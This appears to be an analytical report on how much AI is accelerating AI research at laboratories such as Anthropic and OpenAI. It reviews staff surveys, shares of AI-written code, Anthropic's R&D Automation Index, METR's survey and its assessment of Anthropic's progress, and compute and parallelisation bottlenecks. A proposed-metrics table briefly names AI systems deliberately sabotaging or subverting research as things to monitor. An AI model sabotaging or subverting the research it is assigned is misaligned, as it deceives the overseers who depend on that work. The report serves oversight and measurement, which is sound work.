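Controlled trials of how AI affects AI research are scarce, so most of what the public knows about that effect comes from the companies doing the research. They publish staff surveys, counts of AI-written code, and ratings of how much work their models do. Most of these figures have risen quickly since early 2025, but each could rise without research getting faster, and the companies choose which to release.

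### METR's survey of technical workers

One of the most detailed surveys comes from outside the AI companies. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers, in three different ways, how much AI raised the value of their work. One version asked how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The third asked what fraction of the value of their work they would have produced without AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x. When METR asked about speed instead, the median was 3x.

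The first and third versions should give matching answers, because someone who would have needed two months to do a month's work would have produced half as much value in one month. The answers didn't match, which surprised METR. Some of the range from 1.4x to 2x therefore reflects how people understood the question.

METR's survey sample probably overrepresents AI enthusiasts. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, and those who used AI more reported larger gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that they gave more realistic answers because they knew about the gap between perceived and measured speed in its first trial. Other possible explanations are that they overcorrected or that AI helps less with their work.

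Seven respondents claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. METR could check public work from two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. A few extreme answers barely affect a median, so these overstatements are a reason to distrust the highest claims more than the typical ones.

Respondents put their gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and they expected 2.5x for March 2027. If they exaggerated by the same factor for each year, the growth rates would still be accurate, at 54% in the first year and 25% in the second, which is no sign of acceleration. But the 2025 figure is a recollection and the 2027 figure is a guess, so only the 2026 figure was estimated at the time.

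### Time saved and value gained

METR expects gains in speed to be larger than gains in value, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and has enough computing power for five experiments, each worth 10 points. The experiments would fill her week without AI, but with it they take 30 hours, and she spends the other 10 building an interactive dashboard for her data.

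| Task | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Value in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five experiments | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Dashboard | 50 | 10 | 5 |

AI makes her 1.33 times as fast at the experiments, which she would have run anyway. Across everything she did that week, she finished in 40 hours what would have taken 90 without AI, making her 2.25 times as fast. But the value of her week's work rose only from 50 points to 55, a factor of 1.1. If asked how much more productive AI makes her, she could honestly give any of these figures. The value figure best measures her contribution to the laboratory's progress.

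In METR's example of the engineer who wrote documents and code, the gain in value was between the two speed figures. Here it is smaller than both, because the researcher doesn't have the computing power to run more experiments in the time she saves.

*When AI builds itself*, an article Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that in April Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The article presents it as work that would not otherwise have happened, so Anthropic benefited from fewer errors but did not save four years of an engineer's time.

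### The fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff

The best-known estimate from inside a laboratory is in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report that Anthropic published with the model. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. By comparison, the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents, as METR notes.

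Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases. Cunningham and colleagues call 4x "very likely" an overestimate. The question's wording excludes new projects, but respondents may still have counted extra tasks within their existing ones. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys base their answers on the tasks they do now that they have AI. The researcher with the dashboard would then answer 2.25x instead of 1.33x.

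If Anthropic's staff overestimate their gains by a factor of about 1.5, as the developers in METR's first trial did, the true figure would be 2.7x. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether the error stays proportional as the tools improve. Staff polls in October 2026 gave an even higher figure, about 12x, and the same doubts apply to them.

### Code written by Claude

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The 80% figure counts only merged lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

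The difference in definition used to matter even more. An earlier estimate in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put AI's share at about 50% of merged lines, but probably closer to 90% if single-use scripts were counted. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that in April 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, claimed a share similar to Anthropic's, but he included code that models had co-written. Comparing companies by these percentages is unreliable unless they count the same code.

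Even under a fixed definition, the share of code written by AI could reach 100% without research getting faster, because engineers might spend as long instructing the model and checking its code as they once spent typing. The share also can't exceed 100%, so it can't show further acceleration once AI writes nearly all the code.

Merged lines of code per engineer have no upper limit. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's article also compares current output with 2021 to 2025, which should make the increase look smaller because output was already climbing in 2025. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. It says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, which makes deliberate padding unlikely, but a model may still write a longer program than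 a person would for the same job. Clean-up work that engineers had put off for years also adds lines without necessarily helping research.

The two figures together show that Claude's share could have risen because it added code, without people writing less. If total output grew eightfold and less than a fifth of it can't be traced to Claude, that remainder could be almost 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. But the remainder includes automatically generated files, so people's own contribution could instead have fallen sharply.

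### Work that Claude rates

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Epoch AI developed the scale, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

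Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. A system at AL5 would have to identify a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

Those percentages imply that around two thirds of the work was at AL3, one level below AL4 ("leads"). If many tasks are close to the boundary, a small improvement in Claude could move a large share of them to AL4, and the Index would jump even though researchers gained only a little time. The Index could also rise if staff became more willing to hand over tasks, or if a supervisor who used to give frequent directions started correcting the result at the end instead.

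The share of work that AI leads can also rise because a laboratory adds new work. Suppose people lead 100 equal pieces of work at a laboratory, which then adds 35 minor ones led by AI. AI now leads 26% of the total, although nothing about the original 100 has changed. Using a fixed list of tasks would avoid this problem. Epoch AI has drafted such a list, with more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

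Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using Slack messages and other internal records. These records may leave out guidance that a researcher gave in conversation, which would make the AI look more independent than it was. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges both the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Anthropic could test for bias in the model's ratings by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's scores. It would also need to use the same rating model for both periods, since a newer model might give higher ratings.

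Claude also graded a test of research judgement. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64% of cases, and Opus 4.5's in 51%.

These cases were selected because the researchers had chosen poorly, so a score above 50% does not mean that Claude has better research judgement than they do. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models faced the same decisions, though it still depends on the judge.

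### The training-code test and OpenAI's hundredfold rise

One of Anthropic's tests doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. With each model release, Anthropic gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

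This is good evidence that Claude got better at a well-defined kind of optimisation. Anthropic warns against reading 52x as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original program leaves. Code that engineers have already worked on leaves much less, as in METR's NanoGPT experiment, where the best agent gained only about 1.5%. Cunningham and colleagues note that such gains also have natural limits. If software already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, no researcher, human or AI, can more than double that.

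In its July 2026 announcement of GPT-5.6, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute devoted to "internal coding inference" had grown 100-fold in six months. This compute runs coding agents for OpenAI's own staff.

A share cannot exceed 100%, so one that grew a hundredfold must have started at 1% or less. Growth from 0.01% to 1% and from 0.5% to 50% would both fit the statement, but the first would hardly change how OpenAI does research, while the second would transform it. Cunningham and colleagues assume that inference is still a small part of research spending. The share could also grow because agents ran for longer, made more attempts at each task, or did work that nobody used.

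OpenAI could have used that computing power for experiments, so the increase is evidence that it expected the agents to be worth the computing power they used. This is more persuasive than an opinion in a survey, because a respondent gives up nothing by stating one. But OpenAI could still be wrong about how much the agents help.

### Reasons to publish high or low figures

High figures can help a company attract customers, investors and staff. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect that companies will share strong benchmark results for marketing and recruitment but may not report weak ones. Signs of rapid automation can also support a political argument. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, notes that Anthropic released its figures the same week its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide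 slowdown. The figures may be accurate, but Anthropic had a reason to publish them that week.

Companies also have reasons to keep figures private, even high ones. Chan and colleagues point out that if AI alone did better research than people, publishing the result could raise public fears about unemployment or an uncontrollable intelligence explosion. Details about how a company divides its computing power could help competitors. A company might also withhold evidence that people still contribute a great deal, because that would weaken its claims about what its agents can do alone.

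Regulation could strengthen the incentive to report low figures. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed thresholds at which their automation metrics would trigger limits. A high reading therefore has few consequences for them at present. If reaching a certain share of AI-led work meant pausing development, a company would have good reason to classify borderline tasks as AL3.

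Anthropic's caveats about its own numbers make deliberate exaggeration less likely, but outsiders still can't see which other measurements the company made but didn't publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the available evidence as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". Anthropic plans to publish its new metrics regularly, which would make it easier to notice if it dropped one that had stopped rising. It also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees, so they could check how it produces the figures.

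### What better reporting would contain

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics covering the extent of automation, the pace of AI progress, and how well people can oversee the research.

| Source of the data | Proposed metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI scores on research tasks; comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams; detection of deliberate sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance |
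| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Company records | Number and performance of researchers; division of compute between activities; compute's share of R&D spending; actions AI may take with and without approval |

The fall in required compute comes closest to measuring acceleration directly, since it tracks the improvement in methods that AI is supposed to speed up. The other metrics help to show whether AI is the cause, but most are ambiguous alone. Compute's share of spending can rise just because a company buys more chips. A shrinking research staff would suggest automation, but Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.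 AI could have taken over many tasks during that time without headcount falling.

Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the metrics together. If staff reported a fourfold gain, for example, time-tracking data could show whether they had moved on to new research or now spent most of the week correcting AI-generated code. Laboratories could share their most commercially sensitive figures with governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry-wide totals.

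Cunningham and colleagues have a different list because they want to estimate whether acceleration could sustain itself. They ask laboratories for three main things:

- the growth of algorithmic efficiency, along with the training compute of models released since 2024
- the division of R&D spending between staff, data, experimental compute and inference for research
- direct measures of AI's contribution, such as the share of technical advances that AI produced

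The spending figures would show whether OpenAI's hundredfold increase started from a negligible amount. The share of advances would track research progress more closely than a count of code does, but laboratories would have to agree on what counts as an advance and how to divide credit between a researcher and an agent.

Some improvements would take little effort. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much compute, and with both. METR also recommends surveying managers or productivity researchers about the value their colleagues produce, since they may be less biased than people judging themselves. It wants to repeat its own survey with the same participants, to compare the 2.5x they forecast for March 2027 with what they report then.

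## Why does a faster researcher not mean an equally faster laboratory?

Even if AI made every researcher at a laboratory four times as productive, the laboratory might progress much less than four times as fast. AI speeds up some kinds of research work far more than others. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which extra researchers do not supply. How much these limits matter depends largely on how easily a laboratory can replace a scarce input with a plentiful one.

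### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer architecture, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a share f of it becomes s times as fast. The unchanged part still takes 1 − f, and the faster part now takes f/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding takes 40% of research time and becomes ten times faster, research as a whole becomes 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56, times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the speed-up would be only 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

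The law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. In practice, they can shift their effort towards what AI does well, for example by building more tools or testing more variants of an idea. How much they gain from this depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily people replace one input with another when their relative cost changes. Two inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. For a researcher who divides her time as well as possible, the gain in the coding example is

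(0.6 + 0.4 × 10^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

| σ between coding and other work | Gain in research output | Share of time spent coding afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions, as in Amdahl's law) | 1.56x | 6% |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.89x | 17% |
| 1 (the borderline, where the formula approaches 10^0.4) | 2.51x | 40% |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.6x | 87% |

The same tenfold improvement in coding can therefore raise output by about half or more than fourfold. The share of time spent on coding, shown in the last column, may help tell these cases apart. If researchers spend a smaller share of their time on coding after it gets faster, coding and their other work are probably complements.

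### Ten times the researchers with the same chips

The same reasoning applies to research labour and experimental compute. Economists often describe the relationship with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = (γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is effective research effort, K is experimental compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight on compute. Suppose K and L start at 1 with equal weight, and AI then multiplies L by ten while K stays fixed.

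If σ is 0.5, effective effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or 1.82. If σ is 2, it rises to (0.5 + 0.5·√10)², or 4.3. The gap becomes very large as labour grows further.

| Research labour | Effective effort if σ = 0.5 | Effective effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.82x | 4.3x |
| 100x | 1.98x | 30x |
| 900x | Just under 2x | 240x |

The last row uses the 900-fold increase from Davidson and Houlden's scenario of full automation. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies about the same scenario, and concludes that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck.

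These calculations leave out the compute that the extra labour uses. AI researchers run on chips that a laboratory could otherwise use for experiments, so Cunningham and colleagues also count inference compute as a possible bottleneck.

Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent billions of dollars on R&D compute for experiments in 2024. That spending shows that the company considered the experiments valuable, but it doesn't show whether better researchers could have managed with fewer.

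### Two opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how laboratories responded to changing prices. They assembled 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. If a laboratory keeps its research costs as low as possible, the production function implies

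ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

where H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. When labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, the laboratory uses σ% more compute per employee. In the data, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose even more steeply. The resulting estimate is 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

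The second specification replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run on models nearly as large as its best ones. Each such experiment needs more compute as the best models grow. The estimate in this version is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

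The two versions conflict because they imply opposite price trends. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while a frontier training run comes to need a hundred times as much of it. A frontier-sized experiment then costs ten times as much. Over the period, laboratories devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. If compute was getting cheaper relative to labour, that suggests they were using it to replace labour, but if experiments were getting more expensive relative to labour, it suggests they couldn't do without the experiments.

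With equal weights on the two inputs, ten times as much labour would multiply research effort by 4.6 under the first estimate, but would not increase it if σ is zero.

The data are too weak to settle which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, so they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on research as on training that year, though the two sources may define training differently.

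The first estimate falls to 0.89, on the complements side of the borderline, when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices another way. The data all come from years when people did almost all the research, so even a precise estimate might not hold with hundreds of times as much labour.

### Limits to working in parallel

Adding researchers can also lead to duplicated work, even with plenty of compute, and economic models usually allow for this. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the rate of progress depends on research effort raised to a power λ, and a λ below 1 means that parallel work partly overlaps. If λ were 0.5, ten times the effort would make progress only about 3.2 times as fast. But progress could still reach any speed with enough additional effort.

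Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that no matter how many of today's engineers joined a robot factory, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. He proposes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the "parallelization technology" that lets people and machines divide up work and combine the results. Software that coordinates a team of AI agents is one example of this technology.

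One limit on a laboratory's speed is that some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Suppose a project needs four rounds of experiments, each taking a week to run and a week to analyze. If AI makes the analysis instantaneous, the project takes four weeks instead of eight. A thousand more AI researchers could not shorten it further unless they found a way to run the rounds in parallel or make each one faster.

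The other limit is coordination. Researchers add little if they all pursue the same idea, and copies of one model tend to share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay sceptical of fast takeoff, attributes the limit to the person directing the agents. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. AI could assign the tasks instead, but according to the essay, models will probably have the same difficulty.

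Parallel work may not be a serious constraint at first. AI researchers can share code and experiment records without months of training, so Trammell expects that automation could bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. What happens later depends on how quickly that coordination keeps improving:

- If it improves as fast as the supply of research inputs, it does not slow progress.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates explosively, but later.
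- If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

Hardly anyone has tried to measure this. Trammell suggests giving progressively larger groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, for a fixed period. The results would show at what group size additional agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

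### From written code to released software

Software development has better data on how gains shrink from one stage of work to the next. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

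| Stage of production | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Demirer and colleagues found that commits, their main measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The figures are not fully comparable because the release figure leaves out agents that work alone, whose effect on releases they could not measure. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, so most of the gap remains. Part of the gap may close with time, since the effect on releases built up gradually after developers adopted the tools.

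The researchers explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with further effort, such as review. An elasticity of substitution of 0.25 best fits the figures for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. This means the two inputs are strong complements. With the fitted values, unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10% if people's effort at every later stage stayed the same. Newer agents do better than this model predicts, probably because they also help with the later stages.

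Gains shrink again when software reaches users. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps did not increase. Either the extra apps were poor or people had not found them yet.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the average active developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

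Not all of that increase came from AI. The preferred estimate of AI's effect, which compares developers only with colleagues in the same month, is 1.46x at April 2026 levels of AI use. Developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them, so the exact effect remains uncertain. The increase seems to reflect real work, because the typical pull request became larger and developers added more features.

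The extra code doubled the load on each reviewer, because pull requests across the company rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The share of changes on which human reviewers left written comments also fell, from 39% to 21%. Developers did not reverse changes more often, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but slower damage to the code might not show up in that measure.

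The two studies differ on why the gains grew over time, which matters for recursive acceleration. He and colleagues found that output rose as developers used AI more, but they could not separate this from improvements in the models. When they tested an invented model release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Demirer and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to better models. The effect rose sharply among early users of Claude Code after Opus 4.5 was released, but there was no such rise among early users of autocomplete, whose model did not change. This comparison is suggestive, but the tools and years differ.

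### From software firms to AI laboratories

AI laboratories write, review and maintain large amounts of software, so more code could overload their reviewers too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* includes data on the public code repositories of 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the median gap between these and AI-written ones was 8 percentage points. But the gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few prolific people. Public repositories may also differ from the private code that laboratories use for research.

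The size of the losses in ordinary software is a much weaker guide to AI research. A software company can usually finish a feature without a large experiment, so neither study captures the compute bottleneck that may matter most in a laboratory. But a laboratory can use a new training method on its next model without packaging it or finding customers for it. Much research code also runs only a few times, and may need less review than a product that thousands of businesses depend on.

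A laboratory's gain could therefore be larger or smaller than the 30% increase in releases. The reason to distrust early-stage measures such as lines of code still applies to laboratories, including to the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic. He and colleagues also found that adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. Laboratories with many new experimental programs may be more like the newer repositories.

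### Ways around the bottlenecks

A bottleneck can be temporary. The software company in He and colleagues' study overcame its shortage of reviewers within months, although at an unknown cost. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises companies to move people to the later stages of production, where work piles up. A laboratory could do the same by moving staff from coding to designing and interpreting experiments.

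Smaller experiments can ease the shortage of compute. If a test at one-thousandth of frontier scale reliably predicts the full-scale result, a laboratory can run a thousand such tests with the compute needed for one full-scale test. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility but point out that a fixed advantage does not change whether compute eventually limits progress. To avoid that limit, researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests, and some methods may work only at large scale.

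Choosing experiments better has a similar effect. In the example where σ is 0.5, ten times the labour raises research effort 1.82-fold. If the additional researchers also avoid enough wasted experiments to make the same compute twice as useful, effort rises 3.3-fold. In this way, greater intelligence could substitute for computing power even when more researchers could not. Trammell notes that AI systems may develop better research judgement, and that limits on parallel work apply mainly to the gains from adding researchers.

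There is some evidence that a laboratory can make progress with relatively little compute. Epoch AI describes how DeepSeek stayed close behind OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of OpenAI's training compute. But a follower can skip many experiments by learning from the leader which methods work, and an automated laboratory at the frontier would have no leader to learn from.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* raises the question of why a company with more and faster researchers wouldn't make much more progress, if one with fewer and slower researchers would make much less. One possible answer is that researchers and chips are complementary inputs. With σ at 0.5, cutting labour to a tenth makes research 5.5 times slower, while multiplying it by ten makes research only 1.8 times faster. This asymmetry is plausible around today's staffing levels, because a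 company that spends its budget sensibly avoids having far too many or too few researchers for its chips.

Forethought argues that limited compute and long training runs would slow an automated laboratory without necessarily preventing an intelligence explosion. Whether this is right depends on σ and on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. This growth makes experimental bottlenecks less severe while it lasts.

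## Has progress at Anthropic sped up, and is AI the cause?

Measuring a laboratory's progress directly avoids having to infer it from the gains of individual researchers. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI was responsible for most of the increase. The evidence for a speed-up is fairly good, but the evidence that AI caused it is harder to judge, partly because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

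### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees on the work for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about 15 interviews with key staff and worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who, it believes, know more than anyone else at the company about measuring AI's effect on research.

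The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data it received. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in different areas, and past gains in algorithmic efficiency. METR also saw headcount, records of which employees contributed to which advances, staff surveys, code output, and spending on running AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

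Some of the most important data came from models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. A fourth, "Unreleased 2022", is much older.

METR took no payment for the assessment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. To avoid helping other developers move faster, Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether its findings depended on redacted material.

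thezvi infers that the missing evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence does. That may be true, but METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

### How much faster Anthropic's models improved

METR's main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the company can calculate for unreleased models too. If the score rose by s₁ points a year before October 2025 and by s₂ points a year afterwards, then

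acceleration = s₂ / s₁

METR estimates this ratio at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic therefore made about as much progress on the index as it had in the previous two years.

Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. The lowest is well below 1.5x, so the choice of method adds uncertainty that the confidence interval leaves out.

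METR's overall estimate of about 2x is a judgement based on everything its researchers saw, including what they could not publish. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks. METR reports continuing disagreement within the team, though most of those who worked on the project accept the estimate.

The team did not expect this result. It had thought a marked acceleration unlikely without a large increase in some input, because new improvements get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute. That expectation makes it less likely that the team read acceleration into ambiguous data. But the team also relied heavily on Anthropic's staff to help interpret the data.

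### A faster trend or a single jump?

One company produces only a few frontier models a year, and they are often closely related, so a single exceptional model can look like a faster trend. Suppose a company's score used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 points in the latest year. Its research may have become 1.9 times as fast, or the old rate may have continued while one unusually large model added an extra 9 points. The next year would bring another 19 points in the first case, if the new pace holds, but only 10 in the second.

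thezvi accepts that Anthropic's released models could support the second explanation, with a jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate. He argues that the unreleased models rule it out, because they continue the faster trend after the jump. This is a good reason to include them, but it makes the case for a lasting speed-up depend on a few recent models that outsiders cannot test.

Another good reason to include unreleased models is that METR wanted to know how fast Anthropic's research was progressing, and release dates also depend on safety tests and commercial plans. But the comparison is fair only if every model is dated at the same stage of development. Suppose analysts dated older models by their release and the newest ones by the end of training, two months before release. They would treat 14 months of progress as if it had taken 12, and overstate the latest rate by about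 17%.

The choice of October 2025 as the dividing line could also affect the result. Analysts who pick a date because the trend seems to bend there are more likely to find a difference by chance than if they had picked it in advance. A gradual speed-up would have no natural break, so different dates would give different ratios.

### How the earlier period affects the ratio

A ratio of 1.9 could come from unusually fast recent progress or from unusually slow progress before it. METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was abnormally low. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

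Bot Mutiny describes METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case 1.9x is too high. Alternatively, other developers may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks. Their scores would then be a poorer guide to real ability, and the figure based on Anthropic's models alone might be more accurate.

The arrival of reasoning models complicates the baseline further. Epoch AI tested four measures of capability for signs of acceleration. Across three of them, two straight trends fit best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration.

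METR's baseline of March 2024 to October 2025 covers the period in which laboratories adopted reasoning models. Suppose the pace of progress doubled after the first 11 of those 19 months, then stayed constant. The average pace over the baseline would be about 1.4 times the original pace, so the following year, at twice the original pace, would look about 1.4 times as fast as the baseline even though nothing changed in October 2025. A one-off jump in progress during the baseline would shrink this effect by raising the average. An earlier speedup could therefore explain part of METR's result, but it is unlikely to explain a full doubling.

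The index also favours tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the acceleration may be limited to such tasks. This is a serious concern because the agents perform worse on open-ended research. But METR also found evidence that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, so it is unclear whether the index overstates or understates the acceleration.

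### How METR connects the speed-up to AI

The most obvious alternative cause is faster growth in training compute, which METR confidently rules out after examining Anthropic's data.

If that is correct, Anthropic must have become better at turning compute into capability. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* discusses larger training runs and catching up with competitors as possible explanations for recent gains. METR's finding counts against larger training runs as the explanation at Anthropic, but it doesn't rule out catching up. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods its competitors have already shown to work.

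Progress may also have sped up because Anthropic hired more researchers, ran more experiments, or made a few unusually valuable discoveries. METR had data on headcount and on who contributed to which advances, so it could examine some of these possibilities. But in its main findings, METR rules out only training compute with confidence, and it lists non-AI causes among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration.

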